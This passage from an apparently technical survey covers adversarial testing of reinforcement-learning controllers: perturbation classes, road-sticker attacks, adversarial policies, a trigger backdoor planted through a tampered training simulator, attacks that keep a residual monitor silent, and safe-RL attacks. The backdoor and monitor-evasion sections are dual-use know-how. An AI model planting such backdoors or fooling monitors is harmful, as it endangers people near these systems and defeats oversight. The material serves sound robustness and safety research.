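| Test on the double pendulum | Cost with CoDRA | Lowest cost among the other methods |
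|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine mass combinations | 0.89 | 1.28 (random forces in training) |
| Lower link half as heavy, upper link twice as heavy | 6.17 | 1.65 (random takeover of the action) |

With a force of 4, the CoDRA policies fell in 8% of runs, while the others in the main comparison, which excludes training with random forces, fell in 54% to 100%. With a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, the CoDRA policies fell in 78% of runs and their cost was only marginally lower than that of the others. CoDRA's advantage in the average over masses was within the variation between seeds.

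On the single pendulum, where episodes did not end early, CoDRA was not the best method in any of the main tests. Without a force, its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most when an unrestrained one would cause falls that the controller cannot recover from. Two tasks are too few to establish this. A constant force is also not a worst case, so the table does not show how CoDRA policies would perform against an adversary trained to defeat them.

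### One next position, three causes

If modelling errors can pass for forces, the classes of perturbation may be less distinct than their names suggest. In the lane example they convert into one another exactly:

- a sensor error d has the same effect as an action error of −0.7d;
- a rise D in the growth factor has the same effect as an action error of D times x.

For example, a vehicle at position 0.8 moves to 0.64 if the growth factor is 1.5, if the motor adds 0.24 to the command, or if the sensor reads 0.34 too low. Someone who saw only the two positions could not tell which of these had happened.

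An observation attack on any fixed policy without memory is a kind of action attack. If the adversary shows the policy a false state ν(s) instead of s, the system executes an action drawn from π(· | ν(s)). An adversary that replaced the action directly could produce the same result. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, therefore treat both attacks as changes to the policy. They also prove that there is always an optimal attack that pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so their attack, PA-AD, only has to learn the direction.

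The converse fails because a false reading can only produce actions that the policy would take at some permitted false state. In the ring of three states, the policy that always stays earns 100 from two of the states, and no false observation affects it. An adversary that controls the actions can make it move whenever staying would earn a reward, which reduces its return to zero from every state. In the lane example, the converse holds only because every steering command can be produced by some reading o under the rule −0.7o, and even there the budget limits how far the steering can change.

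Schott and colleagues' formula for the altered transition function shows that an action attack is in turn a kind of change in dynamics. Tessler and colleagues show that their model of occasional takeovers is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the normal response to the agent's action and the response to the adversary's. If the reward penalizes steering effort, an altered command changes the reward directly, while an icy road does not. Tessler and colleagues therefore change the rewards along with the transitions. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) proves a similar equivalence for costs that depend only on the states.

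This converse fails too, because an action attack can only produce movements that the actuators could have produced. In Pinto and colleagues' pendulum task, the motor pushes the cart along a line, while the adversary pushes the pole directly. A sudden push can change the pole's motion without first moving the cart, which no motor command can do. Tessler and colleagues also concede that robustness to altered actions does not extend to every worst case.

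A set of possible dynamics does not always include the action attacks either. If only the growth factor can change, the error D times x is zero in the middle of the lane, so a vehicle there stays put however large D is. A motor that adds 0.3 to the command moves that vehicle to 0.3 at once. To cover the faulty motor, the uncertainty set would also need a sideways push that does not depend on position.

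### What the rewriting loses

These equivalences hold for a fixed policy. The conversion factor between sensor errors and action errors is the policy's response to its readings, so retraining the policy changes that factor.

Suppose the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.9. For the rule −0.7o, this is the same as an action error of up to 0.63, which is more than the rule tolerates. A designer who retrains against action errors of up to 0.63 will find that −1.2o solves the problem, keeping the vehicle within 0.63 of the middle. But with the real sensor, −1.2o turns a sensor error of 0.9 into an action error of 1.08, and the vehicle leaves the road. No other policy would be safe either, since none can tolerate a sensor error above about 0.83. The rewritten problem has a solution only because it gives the policy the true position.

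Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, state that, in general, an agent training against an adversary with a fixed rule faces an ordinary MDP if the adversary applies forces, but a POMDP if it falsifies observations, in which case the agent's best policy may need memory. In a small grid world, their adversary showed the agent a neighbouring square in place of its own and repeatedly drove the ordinary best policy into a trap. A controller with eight memory states, computed against that adversary, reached the goal with almost the full reward, though a different adversary might still defeat it.

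The step-by-step equivalence also fails when the controller has memory. Suppose the lane vehicle steers by −0.7 times the average of its last two readings. An error of d in one reading then has the same effect as two action errors, −0.35d now and −0.35d at the next step. An action test that perturbs single steps would miss the second error.

Memory, however, makes a lasting change in dynamics easier to handle. With D = 0.6, the vehicle at 0.8 commands −0.56 and arrives at 0.88 instead of 0.40. A policy that remembers the last step can work out that the growth factor is now 1.8 and steer accordingly, if the motor is strong enough. If the same event is rewritten as an action error, it becomes an unexplained push of 0.48 that doesn't help the policy predict the next one. The rewriting turns static uncertainty into dynamic uncertainty and discards the regularity that the policy could have used.

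### Choosing which classes to run

For a fixed policy without memory, a tester can use an action test in place of an observation test if the action budget is at least as large as the biggest change in command that a permitted false reading can cause. For the lane vehicle, that change is 0.7 times the sensor error. A controller that withstands every action error within this budget also withstands the false readings, but one that fails the action test may still withstand them. One false camera image may swing the steering from one extreme to the other, and an action budget that wide would defeat almost any controller. The tester then has to run the observation attack itself to learn whether any permitted image causes the failure.

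Passing an observation test is weak evidence of robustness to the other classes, since a policy that ignores its sensors passes every observation test. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* makes the related point that a policy whose actions vary little between neighbouring states is not necessarily robust to changed dynamics, because the change takes effect after the policy has chosen its action. Of the three lane rules, −0.4o reacts least to a false reading but also tolerates the smallest rise in the growth factor.

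Force tests and parameter tests do not replace each other either. On Lee and Lee's single pendulum, training with varied masses gave the lowest cost in the worst mass test (11.78, against 21.85 for RARL) but the highest of all seven methods under the largest force (53.59, against 28.48). Results on this task varied considerably between seeds, so this is only suggestive. Still, it gives a tester reason to test lasting changes in mass or friction separately from pushes, holding each change constant throughout a run so that a policy with memory can adapt as it would in use. After any retraining, the tester has to recalculate the converted budgets or, more safely, rerun the tests for every class.

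## Attacks that change several components at once

Testing each class separately misses attacks that combine classes, and some attacks do not clearly belong to any class. For example, a sticker on a road is part of the environment but does its harm through the camera. A tampered simulator changes observations and actions during training, and the policy stays changed afterwards. Control theorists instead classify attacks by what the attacker knows, can read and can change.

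### A sticker on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road led a Tesla on Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes road patches that look like dirt, designed to attack a production lane-centring system. The patches caused a 100% collision rate in different scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking.

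The class of this attack depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state is the car's position in its lane, the sticker changes the observation function, since the same position now produces a different image. If the state also includes the road's appearance, the sticker changes no function. The camera still shows the road correctly and the car responds to steering as before, but the policy handles this state badly.

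An experiment by Xiao and colleagues on a small robot shows the same ambiguity. They computed a perturbation of the camera image, made it robust to changes in position, rotation and brightness, and printed it as a patch. With the patch mounted straight ahead, the attack succeeded from 55% of viewing angles if the attacker knew the network's weights and from 50% if the attacker could only query the network. With the patch in other positions, the success rates were 29% to 48%. The method is an observation attack, but their conclusion describes the experiment as modifying the environment.

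Calling a sticker an observation attack also overstates the attacker's freedom. In the state-adversarial model, the adversary picks a new false state at every step. A sticker doesn't change, and how it appears in the camera image depends on where the car has already steered. A screen removes part of this restriction because its pattern can change. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a phone to display changing patterns to a physical vehicle programmed to go straight, and the vehicle's steering followed the patterns in both settings tested.

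A vehicle's memory outside the policy can matter more than the policy's response to one image. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks meant to hide traffic signs on four commercial car models. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. A likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

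With such a memory, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect a sign in order to hide it, but only once to create a false one. If there are 20 such moments and they are independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment works overall in only 12% of cases, whereas a false sign that registers 10% of the time at each moment works in 88%. A test on single images would wrongly rank the hiding attack as the more effective of the two.

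Whether a test detects an attack also depends on the safety cost it uses. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch raised one driving planner's rate of unsafe times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% over a set of recorded drives. On one drive examined in detail, patches increased collisions but never took a car off the road or into the wrong lane, so a test that counted only lane departures would have missed the effect.

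### False positions and late messages

False satellite positioning fits the component scheme as an observation attack, because it changes the vehicle's reported position without moving the vehicle. A receiver calculates its location from the timing of satellite signals, so counterfeit signals can make it report the wrong position. But the same receiver may supply the policy, the safety filter and the monitor, in which case one false signal corrupts the input to all three. A test that corrupts only the policy's input would leave the filter and monitor with accurate position data that they would not have in such an attack.

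A delayed message is accurate but arrives late, and the MDP tuple has no component for time. The scheme labels late readings and late commands differently, even though a one-step delay in either has the same effect on the lane vehicle's motion.

If the readings stop, many controllers keep using the last one they received. A lane vehicle that starts at 0.8 would keep repeating the command −0.56 and move to 0.40, −0.08, −0.66 and −1.35. It leaves the road at the fourth step, on the opposite side from where it started.

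Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared several attacks on a small camera-guided vehicle. Supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, had produced its network, but the loop is much the same. They ran each attack for eight seconds in each of ten trials:

| Attack | Average deviation in steering | Change in frame rate |
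|---|---|---|
| Altered commands | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Lane lines projected onto the floor | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delayed camera frames | Below 0.1 | 75.4% |

A monitor that measured only the frame rate would detect the delay but not the other two. The small steering deviation under delay is not reassuring, because Nguyen and colleagues compared each command with the average command in an unattacked run. By that measure, an ordinary command that comes too late hardly counts as a deviation.

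### Another vehicle as the adversary

An attacker who cannot touch a controller's signals may still be able to drive a car next to it. If the other vehicle follows a fixed policy π_o, the controller faces the dynamics

T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_o(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the other vehicle's actions b. Formally, then, the attack changes the dynamics. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that the harm can nevertheless come through what the victim observes.

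They used simulated two-player games between robots. The victims were finished policies, so reinforcement learning could search for a winning strategy, as it can for false observations. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, while the victims had trained for at least 680 million. In one game a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won most of its games without ever standing up. Gleave and colleagues then gave the runner a fixed, typical value in place of the blocker's true position:

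| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against a runner that cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | At most 1% |

A runner that could not see the blocker did worse against a normal opponent but was almost completely protected against the adversarial one. The adversary therefore won by how it looked to the runner, not by getting in the way. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, since blockers that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1% of games.

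In these games the policy received correct observations, unlike the autothrottle at Schiphol, which acted on a false height. The policy still responded badly, so the weakness lies in the policy itself. The board game Go shows this more clearly, because both players see the whole position and cannot collide. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on Go programs that one of its authors learned to carry out without a computer.

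Retraining can change how an attack does harm. When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against one adversary, it learned to beat that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physical interference. Further training has not removed the weakness in Go either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new version of the attack that won 56% of games against KataGo, a leading program, after its developer had added positions from earlier attacks to the training data.

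Road users normally cooperate, unlike the players in these games. Gleave and colleagues chose games with one winner because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task. If another driver is determined to ram a car, the car may have no safe action, so a crash in such a test does not prove that the policy is faulty. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the surrounding vehicles as adversaries and then trains a driving policy to withstand them. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts the attacker to third parties not directly involved in the victim's task. This rules out ramming, but the method assumes that the attacker can observe every agent, which is unlikely in traffic.

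### A simulator altered during training

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, studied a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a policy during training. A chosen signal, called the trigger, later sets it off. The attacker in their study supplies the simulator but cannot read or change the rewards, which the victim computes separately.

On about 1% of training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions usually earn little reward, so the policy learns to take the chosen action whenever it observes the trigger. Protecting the reward channel does not help, because the rewards accurately reflect the bad outcomes of the random actions.

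No single component label covers all three stages of this attack. During training, it changes observations and executed actions but not the simulated physics. After training, the changed component is the policy. In use, the attacker only has to place an object in view of the camera, which records it correctly.

Rathbun and colleagues trained backdoored policies for two robot tasks, crossing an intersection and carrying a ball on a plate. In simulation, the policies took the attacker's chosen action in 92.3% and 93.2% of cases when the trigger was present. Without it, their average returns were 226.7 and 392.7, compared with 238.4 and 441.3 for untampered training, and both differences were within the variation between training runs. On real robots, with a plus-shaped piece of foam as the trigger, one robot drove into another at the intersection, and the robot carrying the ball turned sharply,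 crashed and dropped it. The hardware evidence is limited to videos and the speeds recorded in two runs per task, with no success rate, so it shows that the backdoor can carry over to real robots but not how reliably.

They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator is optimal for the original task. Tests of normal performance would therefore miss a well-made backdoor, and a search over small sensor errors would find it only if the trigger fell within the perturbation budget. Inspecting the simulator's code is a better precaution, though Rathbun and colleagues warn that simulators often add random disturbances on purpose, which could disguise the tampering.

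An attacker may not need to know the learning algorithm to steer training by changing the environment's dynamics. In *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), the attacker only watches the learner's behaviour and slightly adjusts physical parameters of the training environment.

### Classifying attacks by the attacker's resources

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe each attack along three dimensions. The first is model knowledge, which is what the attacker knows in advance about the controlled system, the controller and the monitor. The second is disclosure resources, which are the readings and commands the attacker can observe during the attack. The third is disruption resources, which are the signals or physical parts the attacker can change.

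| Attack | Model knowledge | Data it must read | What it must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking messages | None | None | Delivery of readings or commands |
| Replay of old data | None for the replay itself | The signals to be replayed | The same signals, often with physical tampering |
| Slow bias | Long-run response of the loop and monitor | None | Some readings and commands |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of the controlled system | None | Commands |
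| Covert | Full model | Readings and commands | All readings and commands |

A zero-dynamics attack sends a sequence of false commands whose effects cancel out in the measured quantities while an unmeasured quantity grows without bound. The lane vehicle is immune to this attack because its only state variable is measured.

In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) use a similar scheme for learned controllers. They record the attacker's goal and knowledge, which signals the attacker can monitor or change, and whether the attacker uses an agent inside the environment. The last entry allows for adversarial policies, which Teixeira and colleagues do not mention in their dimensions. However, the survey has no entry for whether a monitor would raise an alarm.

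### Why coordinated changes can stay hidden

A monitor of the usual kind predicts the next reading from the last reading and the command, then raises an alarm if the actual reading differs by more than some threshold. For the lane vehicle, the difference is

rₜ₊₁ = oₜ₊₁ − (1.2oₜ + aₜ).

Teixeira and colleagues place the monitor beside the controller, so it has only the readings that arrive there and the commands the policy issues, with no direct access to the vehicle's true position or the command the motor executes.

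Suppose the vehicle is in the middle of its lane and an attacker adds 0.3 to every command. The monitor can detect this because the next reading is 0.3 instead of the predicted 0. The policy also steers back, and the deviation never exceeds 0.6. Now suppose the attacker also subtracts from every reading the displacement that the false commands have caused. Every reading is then 0, so the policy makes no correction and r stays at zero. The vehicle moves to 0.3, 0.66 and then 1.09, leaving the road at the third step.

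Neither change would be dangerous alone, because the vehicle tolerates command errors of up to 0.5 and sensor errors of up to about 0.71, and the attack needs only 0.3 and 0.66. A controller can therefore pass the observation test and the action test and still fail when both signals change together. Retraining the policy cannot help against this attack, since the sensor readings are identical to those of an undisturbed run and no policy that relies on them could detect the attack.

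A system that drifts by itself is vulnerable even if the attacker can change only the readings. Suppose the error added to the lane vehicle's reading starts at 0.05 and grows by a fifth at every step, as a real deviation would without steering. After the first small jump, r is zero and the readings settle towards the middle as they should, so the monitor would not catch the attack. The vehicle drifts in the opposite direction to the error and leaves the road at step 17. By then the error is far above the 0.71 that the vehicle tolerates, so a test that limited the error to 0.71 would have excluded this attack. A false position signal that follows a physically plausible path could work in the same way.

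Teixeira and colleagues tried four attacks on a laboratory system of four water tanks with a wireless controller. In one, they replayed old readings from one sensor while draining a tank, and the monitor gave no alarm. In another, they slowly introduced errors into one reading and one command until a tank overflowed, again without an alarm. A zero-dynamics attack triggered the alarm only after a tank had run empty. The fourth attack, blocking 90% of the sensor messages, did little harm, partly because the water levels, unlike the lane vehicle, are stable without control.

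Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and widely reported to have damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran, is the best-known case outside a laboratory. Teixeira and colleagues describe it as able to record and manipulate data in an industrial control network, and they treat one of its modes as a replay attack, with old data hiding a physical disruption. Its complexity suggests that its developers knew both the software and the physical process well. The controllers were conventional, but the attack does not depend on how the control rule was made, so a learned policy on the same network would have been just as vulnerable.

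### What each scheme is for

The component scheme tells a tester where to insert a perturbation. The control-theory scheme helps to judge who could produce it and whether anyone would notice:

| Case | Where to insert it in a test | Who could do it | Likely to be noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road sticker | Camera image, fixed to a place on the road | Someone with access to the road and a similar network to design against | Not by checks on the data link, since the image is genuine |
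| False satellite position | Every component that uses the position | Someone able to transmit to the receiver | By an independent position sensor |
| Late or blocked messages | Timing of readings or commands | Someone on the network, with no model | Yes, but it may pass for a poor connection |
| Adversarial vehicle | Behaviour of another agent | Someone able to practise against the policy or a copy | Not by signal checks, since every signal is true |
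| Tampered simulator | Training, then the trigger in use | The simulator's supplier or host | Not in ordinary performance tests |
| Coordinated readings and commands | Both signals together | An intruder on both links with a good model | Not by a monitor beside the controller |

The control-theory scheme also has gaps. Teixeira and colleagues' equations can represent a sticker on a road only as a corrupted reading, even though the person who put it there has no access to any data link. The scheme assumes that the controller has finished training, so it does not cover tampering with the simulator used for training. The calculations also require a linear system and a monitor with a good model of it. A controller that works from camera images rarely comes with a model that can predict the next image accurately, so the calculations cannot show in advance which attacks its monitor would miss.

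A tester of a learned controller can reasonably use the component scheme to build the perturbations and the control-theory scheme to decide which to combine. If readings and commands share a network, one intruder can probably change both, so the tester should perturb them jointly. If they travel over separate, well-protected links, the joint attack requires a much more capable adversary. In either case, the tester should run the monitor during the attack and record whether the alarm came before the loss, because in the water-tank experiment an alarm sounded too late.

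## From perturbation to hazard

The return a controller loses under attack is a poor guide to danger, although most researchers score attacks by it. In the lane example, sensor errors of up to 0.6 greatly lowered the return but never put the vehicle off the road. An attack can also make a controller unsafe while raising its return. Suppose a car earns reward for speed, has to stay below a limit of 1.5, and has a policy that holds the speedometer reading at 1.45. If the speedometer reads 0.1 too low, the car travels at 1.55, which increases its return and breaks the limit at every step.

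Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that an attack on the return of a self-driving car may only make it arrive late. They instead write the safety constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time, and train an adversary on the reversed constraint. The logic gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the constraint and negative if it doesn't. For the lane limit, this value is the smallest 1 − |xₜ| during the run, so it also measures how close a safe run came to the edge.

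### The constrained decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function c(s, a, s′) and a limit κ on the expected total cost. The best policy solves

max over π of E[Σγᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σγᵗcₜ] ≤ κ,

where cₜ is the cost at step t. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to decide in advance how much speed is worth one violation. PPO-Lagrangian, a common training method, adjusts this price during training. It raises the penalty while the measured cost is above κ and lowers it otherwise.

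The limit applies to an average over runs. With κ = 1 and no discounting, a controller can meet the limit with a cost of 1 on every run, or with a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred and none on the rest. The difference hardly matters if the cost counts moments of slight speeding, but a great deal if a cost of 100 means a crash.

### Why raising the reward can raise violations

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied false observations in CMDPs. They call a policy tempting if it has a higher return than the best policy within the cost limit κ. Every tempting policy exceeds the limit, because no policy within it can have a higher return than the best one. So if an attacker raises an optimal policy's return above its normal level, the policy's cost must exceed κ.

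If tempting policies exist and the controller can choose between policies at random at the start of each run, an optimal policy also has an expected cost of exactly κ. If its expected cost were lower, the controller could follow a tempting policy in a small fraction of runs, which would raise the return and keep the average cost within the limit. Any attack that adds to the optimal policy's expected cost therefore breaks the limit.

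Liu and colleagues built two attacks on this basis. The max-cost attack shows the permitted false state whose resulting action has the highest expected future cost in the true state. The max-reward attack does the same with expected future reward. The victims were PPO-Lagrangian policies for simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots (Ant). In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for speed but has a speed limit and two side boundaries. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for circling, but the safe region is narrower than the circle. The budget was 0.05 per measurement for cars and 0.025 for the others. Each cell gives the average return and then the average cost per run:

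| Task | No attack | Max-cost attack | Max-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561; 0.2 | 625; 184 | 625; 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346; 0.0 | 340; 79 | 359; 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703; 1.3 | 693; 66 | 714; 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447; 1.3 | 248; 39 | 296; 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707; 4.6 | 153; 24 | 122; 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187; 4.5 | 186; 67 | 232; 81 |

On Car-Run, both attacks raised the return by 11% and the cost from almost nothing to 184. A tester who looked only at return would conclude that the sensor errors had helped.

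Two of the Circle tasks fit the theory less well. The max-reward attack is meant to raise the return, but it lowered the return by 34% for the car and 83% for the drone. The attack relies on an estimate of future reward that assumes no further attacks, and this estimate may be badly wrong when the attack continues. The cost still rose in both tasks, but the argument about tempting policies can't explain why.

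Attacks that only maximise the change in action did much less harm to safety. Liu and colleagues found that such an attack lowered the return but did not raise the cost much, possibly because a disrupted robot stays away from risky regions. On Car-Circle, the attack was less harmful than random noise. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends safety attacks to groups of controllers, includes this attack for comparison but notes that it does not target cost.

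Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage from a single false reading. If the cost per step is at most C, the expected total cost rises by at most

2Lε[pC + γC/(1 − γ)],

where L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. They interpret the p term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. But the term has almost no weight. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the bracket lies between 99 and 100 whatever p is.

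### An attack built from recordings of safe runs

Both of these attacks require the controller's weights and its estimates of future reward and cost. Fan, Jiang and colleagues did without them in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. Their attacker has 20 recordings of the controller behaving safely and a simulator of the same task, and uses them to build three models:

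1. The constraint score is a network trained to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the attacker's own learning agent visits. States that pay well but that a safe controller avoids should therefore score high.
2. The substitute policy is that same learning agent, trained to earn reward while avoiding high-scoring states.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action.

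At each step, the attacker computes the false observation that would make the substitute policy steer towards the highest-scoring next state, and feeds it to the real controller. This works to the extent that the two policies respond alike. The attack is black-box in that the attacker doesn't need access to the real policy's internals, but the attacker must still read and rewrite observations on the sensor link in real time.

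At the largest budget, the average cost rose from 0.1 to 257 on Car-Run and from 0 to 256 on Drone-Run. A run has at most 300 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so the robots were breaking a limit about 85% of the time. Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim.

Return was again a misleading measure of hazard. As the budget on Drone-Run grew from 0.05 to 0.20, the cost under attack rose from 9 to 256, but the return under attack also rose, from 829 to 964, compared with 1,137 without an attack. A tester who ranked the budgets by lost return would therefore have ranked the most dangerous one last.

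Total cost can also mislead, because violations have little time to add up in a run that ends in an early crash. When Fan and colleagues increased the budget from 0.01 to 0.20 on Drone-Circle, the share of steps in violation rose from 9% to 26%. But the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, so the total cost fell beyond a certain budget. Early endings may also explain why the cost on Drone-Circle in the table above is so low even though both attacks cut the return by about 80%. A test report should therefore give violations per step and the share of runs that ended early, as well as the total cost.

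The attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, but it is not a worst case. On Drone-Run with a budget of 0.10, uniform noise produced an average cost of 129, compared with 66 for the attack.

Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small, camera-guided wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments, in none of 5 with random noise of the same size, and in none of 20 without perturbation. The attack changed the numbers that encode the camera image inside the software, so it represents an intruder with access to the perception system rather than someone manipulating what the camera sees.

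### Which defences reduced the cost

Liu and colleagues had released six defended versions of their policies. They had trained three of them under perturbed observations. The other three came from regularisation, which penalises a policy during training if its actions change when the observation does. Fan and colleagues attacked all six with a budget of 0.10 and measured the average cost per run:

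| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training under random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Training under max-reward attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Training under max-cost attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Regularisation, largest change in action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularisation, max-reward attacks | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded, as it barely did the task |
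| Regularisation, max-cost attacks | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

These results reverse those of Liu and colleagues. In their tests on Car-Circle, policies trained under max-cost or max-reward attacks had costs between 1.4 and 9.0 under those attacks, while the regularised policies had costs between 84 and 126. The perturbation budget may be part of the reason, since Liu and colleagues trained and tested with 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy per defence and task, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over five. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a designer can't rely on either defence without testing it against several attacks. Regularisation also lowered the attack-free return on Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553.

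Driving more slowly also helped. Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, another constrained training method, had returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the usual victim. They had no violations under attack at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual victim. This fits the theory, because a policy that gives up some return can keep the slack that an optimal policy lacks.

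### States from which no policy can recover

A violation count often rises too late to be useful, because a controller can lose the ability to prevent a loss long before the loss happens. In the lane example, the vehicle's motor can steer by at most 0.15 in either direction. Full steering towards the middle takes the vehicle from x to 1.2x − 0.15, which is less than x only if x is below 0.75. Beyond 0.75, the vehicle drifts outwards whatever the policy does, so the loss is already certain even though the cost stays at zero until the vehicle passes 1.

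Now let the vehicle start in the middle with a sensor that always reads 0.6 too low:

| Step | True deviation | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| 14 | 1.01 | 0.41 | −0.15 |

The vehicle crosses 0.75 at step 5 and leaves the road at step 14. If the attack stops at step 6, the policy immediately steers inwards as hard as the motor allows, but the vehicle still leaves the road at step 15. The vehicle stays on the road only if the first correct reading arrives by step 4. An alarm at step 5 would therefore be too late, even though it would come nine steps before the vehicle leaves the road.

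With a stronger motor, the same error would push the vehicle no further than 0.84, and it could return from there. The steering limit reduces the largest sensor error the vehicle tolerates from about 0.71 to 0.54, with the same policy and sensor. A robustness result for a policy therefore applies only to the actuators used in the test.

A loss can follow even from the middle of the lane if the sensor can be wrong by 0.6 indefinitely. But Leveson and Thomas also require a hazard to be a state that designers want to prevent, not one that the system must be in to do its job. This excludes the middle of the lane and makes |x| > 0.75 a sensible definition of the hazard. A cost function that counted steps with |x| > 0.75 would register the attack at step 5 instead of step 14.

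### From hazards back to commands

Engineers can look for dangerous perturbations by working backwards from the hazard. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts list the losses and hazards, draw the control loops, identify the unsafe control actions, and then work out what could cause each one. An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The definition specifies a context because designers would not include a command that is always unsafe.

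There are four kinds of unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brake, and the lane vehicle with limited steering has equivalents:

| Kind | Aircraft brake | Lane vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking after landing | No steering at a deviation of 0.7 |
| Provided | Braking during a normal take-off | Outward steering at 0.7 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Inward steering starts only beyond 0.75 |
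| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Steering to one side continues past the middle |

For the last step, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the possible causes into four classes by where in the control loop the problem starts. The controller may give an unsafe command despite correct feedback, or the feedback may not show the true condition. The other two classes cover safe commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly describes them as cases where the system does not execute the command properly or the controlled process does not respond as expected.

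These classes correspond to the policy, the observation, the action and the dynamics, so a tester can turn each scenario in the last three classes into a perturbation of the matching component. The adversarial blocker that beat a runner by lying on the ground belongs to the first class because the runner's observations were correct.

Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. They don't let analysts omit an unsafe command on the assumption that a safeguard will catch it, since the safeguard may fail too. For a learned controller, this means listing the policy's unsafe commands even if a safety filter sits between the policy and the motor.

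### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

STPA is harder to apply to a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, because the network has no separate command such as "avoid the obstacle". Senczyszyn and colleagues adapt STPA to such networks in a method called RL-STPA. They divide the mission into phases and fly the policy through each phase under a grid of perturbations. They then infer the unsafe control actions from the recorded flights, revise the reward or the training conditions, and repeat. The similarly named *STPA-RL* (2024) describes a different method, which converts the results of an ordinary STPA into an MDP, trains an agent in it and records the paths that end in hazards.

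The drone in Senczyszyn and colleagues' case study has to deliver a package in a simulated forest. They trained its policy for 20 million steps and then tested one phase, flying round a tree to a point on the other side, with 20 flights per condition:

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
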